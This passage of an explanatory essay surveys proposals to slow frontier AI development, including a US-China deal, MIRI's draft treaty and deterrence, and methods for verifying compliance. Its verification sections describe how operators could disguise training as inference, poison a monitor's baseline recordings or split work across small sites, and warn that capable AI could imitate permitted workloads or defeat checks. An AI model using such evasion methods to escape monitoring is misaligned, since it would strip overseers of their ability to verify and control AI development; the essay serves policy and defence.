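Pachocki proposes turning companies' own safety frameworks into mandatory "safety bars" that a developer must meet to continue. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Lehane says that a developer that can't meet a standard without slowing down should slow down.

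Under this design, a developer stops when it fails the standard and resumes when it passes, whatever its rivals are doing. A careful developer therefore doesn't have to wait for a careless one. Safety work also becomes a way to get ahead, since a company that skips it has to stop.

The difficulty with a mandatory rule is choosing the standard that developers must meet. OpenAI's policy calls for a halt in development at a certain threshold for automated research, and Anthropic's threshold is much lower. A law that required the same halt at Anthropic's threshold would have stopped Anthropic's development in November 2026, at least until the company had specified adequate safeguards. With OpenAI's threshold, the law would probably have stopped nobody. Companies can therefore all support mandatory rules and still disagree about whether anyone should stop.

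The effect of an agreement also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Pachocki thinks that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. If developers must prove that a system is safe, they may be unable to, and the rules will work like a pause. The same uncertainty will let everyone continue if regulators must prove that the system is dangerous.

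Neither Pachocki nor Lehane says what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. A fine would not deter a company that expected to gain more than the fine by winning the race, so a regulator would need the power to stop a training run. A national regulator would have no power over foreign developers. OpenAI therefore wants compatible international standards, and in June it called for an international organisation that could help slow frontier development, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports.

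### Slowing only the research that AI does

Governments could leave most uses of AI alone and limit only the work that might set off an intelligence explosion. Lehane writes that developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do it safely. But a ban on full autonomy alone would be easy to evade, because a company could employ one person to approve everything the AI proposed.

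A stricter rule would require people to do a substantial share of the work themselves. If they did a quarter of it, Amdahl's law would cap the overall speed-up at fourfold, however fast the AI became. But inspectors would have to be able to tell whether people were doing the work or just signing off on what the AI had done.

Waiting periods, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes between generations of models, are easier to check. They also slow development more when progress is fast. Suppose a company gets little useful work done during a 90-day wait. If a generation normally takes nine months, the wait extends it to a year. If AI has cut the work to one month, the wait extends it to four, so the company produces three generations a year instead of 12.

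A third option is to limit the compute used for research and training. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests requiring frontier companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. He thinks that research and training now take about half, and that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. His estimate is plausible. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, cutting research compute from 50 to 20 per cent of a company's total would slow research by 37 per cent.

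The effect would wear off as companies bought more chips. A company with 2.5 times as many chips could do as much research with a fifth of them as it now does with half, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering the share allowed for research. But the rule would be hard to describe as a cartel, because customers would get more computing power and probably lower prices.

The United States could adopt this rule without waiting for China. Kokotajlo argues that it would also be the most effective way to slow China, since Chinese developers copy so much from American ones, though a long slowdown would give them more reason to do their own research.

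### Plan A: a deal between the United States and China

Kokotajlo and five co-authors have also proposed a much larger agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Their non-profit, the AI Futures Project, released it in July, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It is a year-by-year scenario, which they present as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

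Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes an agreement in which the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Companies continue to train models there, but only up to a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the ceiling, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and set large numbers of those systems to work on alignment. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue.

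Under one possible agreement, each member country would regulate its own companies. Other countries with large AI programmes or a part in making chips would join later, in return for benefits such as access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Companies would also publish nearly all their research, but not their trained models. A company would then have less reason to race for a better method, because its rivals could copy it immediately.

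Publishing research also helps anyone running a secret project. The AI Futures Project expects governments to find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculates that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks such a small project could succeed in two years should expect the big companies to succeed in a few months. This is a good argument for Plan A over no agreement, but it doesn't show that Plan A is better than a stricter agreement.

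The United States and China might not want a deal at the same time. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that waiting favours them, and would become interested if they realised they weren't going to catch up. *AI 2040*'s critics doubt they will conclude this. One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, puts the American lead at about eight months and isn't sure whether it will grow. A co-author of Plan A replied that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal. But that means the leading country will be least interested when the other is most interested, unless both fear losing control. Plan A's authors put the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent.

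### Who would settle a dispute?

The same critic objects that Plan A explains how each country could watch the other and destroy its data centres, but not how they would settle a dispute before resorting to that. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider this safe, while American ones want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China gives way.

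The co-author replied that the team had deliberately left the rules loose and would welcome a better system. Bargaining may be unavoidable between two powers that won't let anyone outvote them. But they could at least agree in advance that a disputed method stays banned until both approve it. This rule would give each country a veto and slow some harmless research, but it would settle the 2031 dispute without a crisis.

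If diplomacy fails, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. The United States also builds its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China builds its own in a country such as Canada, so that each can destroy the other's new data centres without attacking its cities. Each side keeps the computing power it had before the deal, so if the deal collapses, both should return to roughly where they started.

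In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that deliberately exposed data centres could tempt a country to strike first or seize them, and that a false alarm could lead a country to destroy them. He also thinks the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could volunteer, since hosting the data centres would give them influence. That answers the second objection but not the danger of a false alarm. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether a research project had become dangerous.

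### Could a slowdown end in a sudden jump?

If chips and methods keep improving during a slowdown, progress could be faster afterward than it would have been without the slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies this objection to Plan A, which holds back software while letting the stock of chips grow. Under the plan, total compute increases about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

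| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an explosion compared with 2030 | Duration, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

The extra chips could make an intelligence explosion possible if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented one. Companies would also have a stock of published methods that the agreement had banned, and a company that broke the agreement could use them immediately.

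Destroying the new data centres would remove much of the danger, but Forethought doubts that governments would do it. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but under Plan A it also deters countries from punishing a cheat, because a country that destroys the cheat's data centres expects to lose its own in return.

The threat would also become less believable as the agreement succeeded, because countries would depend more on AI. Suppose losing its own data centres would be a tenth as bad for a country as letting a rival's intelligence explosion go wrong. It should then carry out the threat if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. Once its economy depends so heavily on AI that the loss would be 40 per cent as bad, the chance has to be above 40 per cent. Forethought thinks the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent the cheat from rebuilding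 quickly, which would make the threat even more damaging to carry out.

China would have an extra reason to hesitate, because by Forethought's figures the United States would have less than twice as much compute as China in 2040, but ten times as much if both sides destroyed the new data centres.

Kokotajlo says the cost is deliberately high, to stop countries from destroying data centres over a trade dispute. He argues that if countries aren't frightened enough to act, the danger is probably modest and the world is still better off than it is now. This argument holds only if countries judge the danger correctly, and he says his number one concern is bad judgement by regulators.

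Forethought favours banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly, an idea that the 80,000 Hours interview credits to Tom Davidson. If that agreement collapsed, countries would have to build new chips before they could use them. Kokotajlo is sympathetic, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and thinks new methods are more likely than bigger models to break existing safety techniques. Secret projects can also get hold of algorithms more easily than chips. Forethought's best reply is that governments could limit chips at first and allow more later, but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

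### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal to restrict both computing power and research. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate compliance checks.

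The agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The ban is strict by present standards, since DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip ran at half its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore carry out a training run that required monitoring without being noticed, but would struggle to carry out a banned one.

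A limit on compute becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a result that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²² in about four years, and nobody would need permission to produce it. A breakthrough could make this happen sooner. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

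The agreement therefore also bans research that advances general AI or makes the rules harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They call the ban regrettable but necessary. Plan A instead calls for publishing research so that outsiders can find dangerous mistakes. Publication is better if the main dangers are secrecy and bad judgement, but a risk that somebody could discover how to build superintelligence with few chips would favour a ban.

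The halt would continue until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Suggested tests include years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

A sudden jump is still possible under MIRI's design. It restricts research but allows companies to keep their chips and add more, so a country that left the agreement could move quickly. Scher and colleagues concede that if the chips and their supply chain were dismantled, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They allowed the chips to remain so that people could keep using AI, and because they thought this would be easier to accept politically.

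Their draft mainly controls the training of new models, and it may also have come too late for that to be enough. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would need more intrusive controls once existing models could substantially automate AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point may be close or already past, so a halt that began now might also have to restrict how people use existing models.

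### What would a delay cost?

Superintelligence might cure diseases and make people much richer, so a long delay could lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million more deaths. But if the delay also removed a 10 per cent risk of extinction, it would save on average 800 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, so it would easily be worthwhile.

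But if superintelligence could prevent every death as soon as it arrived, the delay would cost 600 million lives. The delay would still be worthwhile if it removed the whole 10 per cent risk, but not if it only halved that risk. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and poverty and illness, which would weaken it.

Limiting AI development would sacrifice less if people could keep using the AI they already have. Plan A's supporters forecast that the economy would roughly double every year in the plan's scenario. But even if AI capabilities were frozen at today's level, businesses and scientists would still have years of improvements to make.

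A delay would also hold back the smarter models that Pachocki wants for defence. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be easier than defence. The strength of each argument depends on how many developers an agreement stops. One that stops nearly everyone reduces the need for better defences, while one with many gaps might leave its members exposed.

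No agreement is likely to last forever. The START nuclear treaties survived for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Astral Codex Ten cites both and argues that governments should therefore finish the necessary safety work within a decade or two. MIRI argues that leaders can shorten a long halt if alignment turns out to be easy, but might not be able to extend a short one if it turns out to be hard. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, uses arms control only to show that governments have done similar things before, and says this doesn't mean that stopping development would be easy.

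### A country outside the agreement starts a large project

If a country outside any agreement trained a frontier model on 20,000 H100 chips, it would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours and reach 10²⁶ in about four months, assuming the same speed as before.

Under MIRI's agreement, members would already have tried to stop the country from getting chips by controlling exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. They would now turn to diplomacy, visa bans and sanctions. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) proposes much the same, with members also sharing intelligence. Sanctions often take longer than four months to work. Members could continue to use their old models, but they couldn't train better ones without breaking their own rules. If the project looked likely to succeed, they would have to disrupt it, and Scher's talk lists destroying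 infrastructure as a possible measure.

Plan A gives its members more time. They would control the supply of new chips and could offer a country outside the agreement access to AI, money and membership. If it refused, they could use their far greater computing power to stay ahead by raising their own capability ceiling. Kokotajlo describes adjusting the speed of development in this way to stay ahead of secret projects, and this could also work against an open one.

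But the outsider could read the members' published research, and if it began to catch up, the members would have to develop AI faster than they thought safe. Staying ahead also wouldn't stop the outsider from losing control of its own system, though it might help the members contain the damage. If the members decided to use force, Plan A's arrangements in Canada and Mongolia wouldn't help, because the outsider's data centres would be in its own territory. MIRI's agreement is therefore more likely to lead to an early confrontation with an outsider, while under Plan A an outsider is more likely to determine how fast the members develop AI.

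### Deterrence without an agreement

Even without an agreement, countries could deter one another from building superintelligence. A country that builds it may be able to dominate the others, or may lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and that threat might persuade the country not to start. This idea is often called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre.

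Governments can threaten to sabotage or attack a rival's AI project without signing a treaty or trusting the rival's promises, and each decides for itself when a project has gone too far. This is also the main weakness, because without an agreed limit, a country may not know what would provoke an attack, and its rivals may disagree about what it is building. Quiet sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it deters a country only if the country knows about the threat. If engineers mistake a corrupted training run for an ordinary fault, they will fix it and continue.

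Open attacks are easier to understand and much more dangerous. Many American data centres are in Northern Virginia, close to Washington, and Kokotajlo fears that missile strikes there could lead to a world war. A country would also be under pressure to attack early, because a rival that had built superintelligence might be able to prevent any attack. A 5 per cent yearly risk of a mistaken attack would mean a risk of about 40 per cent over ten years.

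Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes mutually assured compute destruction as a version of MAIM. Plan A is meant to make the threat safer by giving both sides a clear view of each other's research and putting the targets far from their cities. Without such an agreement, countries could still sabotage one another, but they would know less about their targets and be more likely to hit a rival's home territory.

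## Could anyone check that an agreement is kept?

Governments could probably find a very large secret data centre today, and with a few years of work they could check roughly what the chips in declared data centres are doing. But they have no good way to tell whether a company is using those chips to discover better methods of building AI, which is what matters most for self-improvement.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), concluded that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing if they came into force immediately, but that five years of serious effort would make verification possible. Its assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites.

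| What to check | Method | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | International chip register | Proposal, though researchers already trace many chips from public information | Misses chips sold before it starts |
| Data centres | Satellite images and electricity records | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| Declared data centres | Inspections | Routine for nuclear material, a proposal for AI | Inspectors can't see what software is doing |
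| Work on declared chips | Probes that measure electric current | Prototypes tested on single chips | The operator can corrupt the recordings used for comparison |
| Work on declared chips | Security features inside the chips | Some exist, others are proposals | Both sides must trust the chip's maker |
| Work on declared chips | Network taps and recomputed samples | Tap design and separate techniques, no complete system | Work whose results never leave the building |
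| Activity inside companies | Interviews and whistleblowers | Some legal protection exists; treaty interviews are a proposal | Staff may be loyal or afraid |

### Counting the chips

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

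Governments could use a register to track AI chips. The factory would record each chip's serial number, buyers would report where they had installed it, and inspectors would visit data centres to check the numbers against the register. If a chip left the factory and never turned up, somebody would investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this would work for new chips, because governments could halt production at the few factories involved if tracking failed. China makes some AI chips of its own, so its factories would have to admit inspectors too.

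Chips that companies already own are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the others, leaving around a million, or 5 per cent, untraced. Plan A expects governments to miss only 1.5 per cent, or about 300,000 chips. Governments should do better than Epoch AI because they can force companies to disclose their records, but nobody has shown that they could miss so few.

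A chip's owner is also easier to find than the chip itself. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house about 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

### Finding data centres from outside

Satellite images can show how a building gets rid of heat, though not the chips inside it. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts (MW). It usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

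Electricity companies can look for data centres by finding customers whose demand hardly changes between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern, so this method can only identify possible data centres. A government hiding a project could also stop its electricity companies from sharing their records.

In practice, researchers who rely on public sources can miss much larger sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that obscure data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. Even when Epoch AI understands a site perfectly, it may not know who is using it. For reasons like these, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), MIRI's catalogue of methods, recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to spot rogue data centres.

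### What inspectors would see

Inspectors could count chips, check seals and cameras, and look for cables the operator hadn't declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does similar work to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the agency's methods might apply to AI.

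The comparison with nuclear inspections works well for counting chips but poorly for monitoring how they are used. Enriching uranium to weapons grade takes time and changes the material in ways that inspectors can measure. A data centre can switch from permitted to banned work in seconds, with no visible change to the racks. Inspectors would therefore need to leave monitoring instruments in place between visits.

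### Measuring a chip's power supply

One such instrument is a probe around the cable that powers a chip. Training repeatedly updates a model's parameters, and each update briefly lowers the current. Ordinary use of a finished model, called inference, involves no such updates. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of recording, their software could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

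They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. The best disguise updated only a small set of parameters and mixed the updates with inference. Software trained on the other three disguises detected it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in current raised this to at least 98 per cent.

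The weakness of this approach is that inspectors have to anticipate how people will cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids this by recording the operator's declared work and flagging anything that looks different. In a day of testing, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

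At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them by waiting until many chips raised the alarm together, as would happen during a large training run, but they would then be more likely to miss small experiments.

An operator could also cheat while inspectors were making the original recording. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm's threshold completely hid one kind of secret training. The monitor still detected undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the problem. These experiments used a small model on one chip, and Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the monitor.

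### Chips that report on themselves

Chips already measure their own power use and temperature, but the operator's software reports the readings, so the operator could fake them or replay old ones. Some leading chips support confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area of the chip and provides a signed statement of what ran there. Inspectors can check that statement remotely, but they have to trust the company that designed the chip.

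Newer proposals would make a chip report its location or stop working when a licence expires. Harack and colleagues see serious problems with these proposals. A modern chip is so complex that nobody can check its whole structure without destroying it, so China might suspect a hidden American switch in an Nvidia chip, and the United States might suspect a Chinese one in a Huawei chip. Designing the new features and getting them into enough data centres would also take several years. Rapid growth in the number of chips would help. If the world's stock doubled every year, chips with the new feature could make up three quarters of it after two years, although the old chips would still work.

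### Recomputing samples of the work

Inspectors could ask an operator to prove what a data centre did by repeating some of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this but have not built it. It would work as follows:

1. The device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and calculates a short fingerprint of all the data that passes through.
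2. Inspectors receive the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility reruns the work and reports whether the results match, without showing the data to the inspectors.

If one in a thousand of the operator's records is false, checking 3,200 at random will find at least one false record 96 per cent of the time, however many records there are. If one in a million is false, the same number of checks will find one only 0.3 per cent of the time. Random sampling is therefore a good way to catch regular cheating, but it will usually miss a rare lie, even an important one.

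Rerunning AI work doesn't always give exactly the same answer, so some information could be hidden in the differences. The device also monitors only the cables that leave the building. This would make it hard to send out the results of secret work, but it wouldn't directly reveal AI agents communicating with one another inside. Cankaya and colleagues think taps on the internal network could help detect them.

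The operator could instead supply a mathematical proof that a computation was correct, without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such proofs don't require trust in anyone's hardware, but the amount of computation they need is still a major obstacle. It takes less computation for a developer to save copies of a model during training and for inspectors to repeat randomly chosen stretches, which makes cheating riskier but doesn't rule it out.

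Harack and colleagues propose that rival countries build and guard a neutral data centre together, where programs could check each side's secret data without either side seeing the other's. No such data centre exists, and each side would have to be confident that the other had not tampered with it.

### Asking people

Interviews can reveal things that no instrument measures, such as why a team started a project or whether managers told staff to hide it. Under MIRI's draft agreement, interviews and whistleblowers would be the main ways to check that the ban on certain research is kept. Governments could set up interviews faster than new hardware, but Harack and colleagues warn against relying on interviews alone, because people may lie and inspectors may learn secrets they shouldn't.

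Large conspiracies are hard to keep secret. If 500 people work on a secret project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. With 50 people it is 39 per cent. AI agents would make violations harder to detect, because a project that uses them to do most of the research needs fewer people who might talk. A government could also choose loyal staff and threaten their families, and then 1 per cent would be far too high an estimate of each person's chance of reporting.

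### Research that a compute limit would miss

Most of these methods are best at detecting a large training run, but AI could improve itself through many small experiments. Suppose a company has 16,000 H100 chips and runs each experiment on 16 of them for 35 hours, at half their peak speed. Each experiment takes about 10²¹ operations, a tenth of the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would require approval. In a year the company could run about 250,000 of them, using 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in total, or 250 times the draft's limit for a single run.

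To enforce MIRI's ban on such research, inspectors would have to recognise what an experiment was for. A company might truthfully say that it was making its chatbot cheaper to run, even though the same discovery would help it train a more capable successor.

Kokotajlo's cap on research compute would be easier to check because inspectors wouldn't have to judge each experiment. But a company could still use its allowance to find better methods, and AI researchers might be most useful for that work.

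AI agents that do research are even harder to detect. When an agent reads results, writes code or plans an experiment, it is running a model that is already trained, so its chip is doing inference. A probe could not easily distinguish an agent designing its successor from one answering a customer's question. It might detect experiments that involve training, but not the planning and analysis between them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that models can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run.

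### Signs of AI-driven research

To find out whether AI was driving its own development, outsiders would need information that only the company has. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of it, but each chooses its own measures. An agreement could require every developer to disclose the same things:

| Disclosure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for research, training and customers | Whether research is expanding | The company could count research agents as customers |
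| Agents' working time, and how often people step in | How much of the research people still direct | People may approve work without reading it |
| Every model in internal use, and which models helped to build it | How quickly one generation follows another | The company could call a new generation an update |
| Who approved each major change to training | Whether people still decide what to adopt | A signature doesn't prove that anybody understood the change |
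| Capability gained from a fixed amount of compute | How fast the company's methods are improving | The company could hold back its best methods |

The last would be the most useful, because it measures the progress that a limit on training runs misses. For example, an evaluator could ask a company to train a small model every three months with the same amount of compute and its latest methods. If the gains from one model to the next became much larger, something in the company's research had changed. The evaluator would need to see only the results, not the methods. A dishonest company could use last year's methods, but its researchers would know, so the test would work better alongside private interviews with them.

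None of this is ready to become a standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists ways to measure the automation of AI research, and to make authorities aware of internal deployments, as open research problems. Evaluators who already work inside companies could try out such measures now, but they have no comparable arrangement with Chinese developers.

### How large a project could stay hidden?

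Suppose somebody secretly trains a model on H100 chips for a year. Running at half its peak speed, each chip performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations that year. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that each chip draws about 1 kilowatt. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and network equipment. Each chip costs about $31,000 at 2025 prices.

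| Size of the training run | Chips | Power | Cost of chips | Would outsiders notice a single site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 63 | 0.06–0.1 MW | $2 million | Almost certainly not, as it fits in a container |
| 10²⁵ | 630 | 0.6–1 MW | $20 million | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ | 6,300 | 6–10 MW | $200 million | Perhaps, as it is near the limit for satellites |
| 10²⁷ | 63,000 | 63–95 MW | $2 billion | Probably, unless a government hid it well |

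The run of 10²⁶ operations is the most worrying of these. It would need only about 0.6 per cent of the million or so chips that might be unaccounted for, and a rich company or a medium-sized country could afford it. If satellites and electricity records had a 50 per cent chance of revealing the project, chip records 30 per cent and staff 39 per cent, the chance that at least one of them would reveal it would be about 79 per cent. But these chances are guesses, and a government good at hiding a building would probably also be good at hiding purchases and silencing staff.

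A project aimed at self-improvement would need compute for experiments and AI researchers as well as for the final training run. If the experiments and researchers used nine times as much compute as that run, the project would need 63,000 chips and be much easier to find. But if methods keep improving threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites, a project that needs 6,300 chips today would need only 78 in four years. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of verification.

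The cheat could also spread the work over many small sites. The draft agreement allows a site to have 16 unmonitored H100s, and a simulation in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) suggested that somebody could exploit this by connecting many such sites over the internet. MIRI has since proposed limiting memory as well, which would nearly double the cost of cheating and require five times as many sites. Training a frontier-scale model would take tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. That should be hard to keep secret, though a smaller model would need fewer sites.

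Hiding a data centre under the sea would probably not be worth the difficulty. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could supply the power and cooling for 100,000 chips, but repairs would be very difficult. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day. Satellites could also observe the ships that laid the cables. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised factory more likely.

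### Would this be more intrusive than the INF Treaty?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors counted them and watched the owners destroy nearly 2,700. Each side could then make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, though this limit later fell. For 13 years, American inspectors also kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, where they checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

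These inspections were very intrusive for their time, but the inspectors needed to know only whether a banned missile was there, not how the factory designed its missiles. AI verification would be much more intrusive in one respect, because inspectors would have to check continuously what permitted machines were doing, and the same machines might be serving hospitals, banks and spy agencies. It could be less intrusive in another respect if instruments reported only whether the operator had kept the rules and few foreigners had to enter the building.

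The INF Treaty also shows the limits of good inspections, which can provide evidence of cheating but can't make governments agree on what to do about it. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

### Trade secrets and national security

Information that proves a company is keeping an agreement can also help its rivals. Daley points out that even simple reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could store the reports and learn more from them later with better AI.

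He describes how this could become a vicious circle. A country that fears spying gives inspectors less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Better instruments might not help if they were also better for spying. Daley suggests designing each instrument so that the inspected side can confirm exactly what it collects. Cankaya and colleagues' device is meant to do this by letting the operator see every fingerprint it sends to the inspectors.

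Exempting military data centres would avoid much of the conflict but create an obvious hiding place. If governments exempted 5 per cent of today's chips, about a million would fall outside the agreement, enough for more than 150 projects of 6,300 chips each. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could visit them without seeing that equipment.

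No system will catch every violation, so governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a scientific calculation. The talks failed, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. Governments could similarly ban huge AI training runs, which are easier to see, but not the research that drives self-improvement.

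### How long would it take to build?

Developing new chips and building trust would take the longest. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chips, such as network taps, might take only months of concentrated work to design, build and install. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of theirs in a few months. But a system that the American and Chinese governments would both rely on in thousands of buildings would require much more than a working demonstration.

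Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing ways to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests before governments agreed on the treaty in 1996. Anthropic makes a similar point about the INF Treaty and says that AI developers don't have decades. Daley thinks laboratories, chipmakers and governments should start short joint trials of verification instruments now, without waiting for a treaty. Negotiators would then at least know what the instruments could detect and what secrets they leaked.

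AI progress could also make the instruments obsolete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI can't defeat. An AI system that could find flaws in a network tap, or learn to imitate the electrical current drawn by permitted work, would be much better at cheating than the people who have tested these instruments so far.

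The checks have to be quick as well as accurate. If inspectors discover a secret project only after it has trained a model and copied it elsewhere, they are too late to stop it. Slow detection can also make rivals give up restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

An agreement that started before the instruments were ready would have to use cruder rules. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest switching off chips whose work inspectors can't verify. An inspector with an electricity meter can confirm that a data centre is off without learning its secrets, but the owner loses the use of the chips.

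## How far have companies and governments got in coordinating?

By early December 2026, nobody had signed an agreement limiting how fast AI may improve. The heads of most leading American AI companies had called for a slower pace, and Anthropic and OpenAI had given outside evaluators access. The American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss AI's risks and to warn each other of serious incidents.

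| Step | Does it bind anyone? | Does it limit AI development? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' *Pacing the Frontier* statement | No | No | There is nothing to check |
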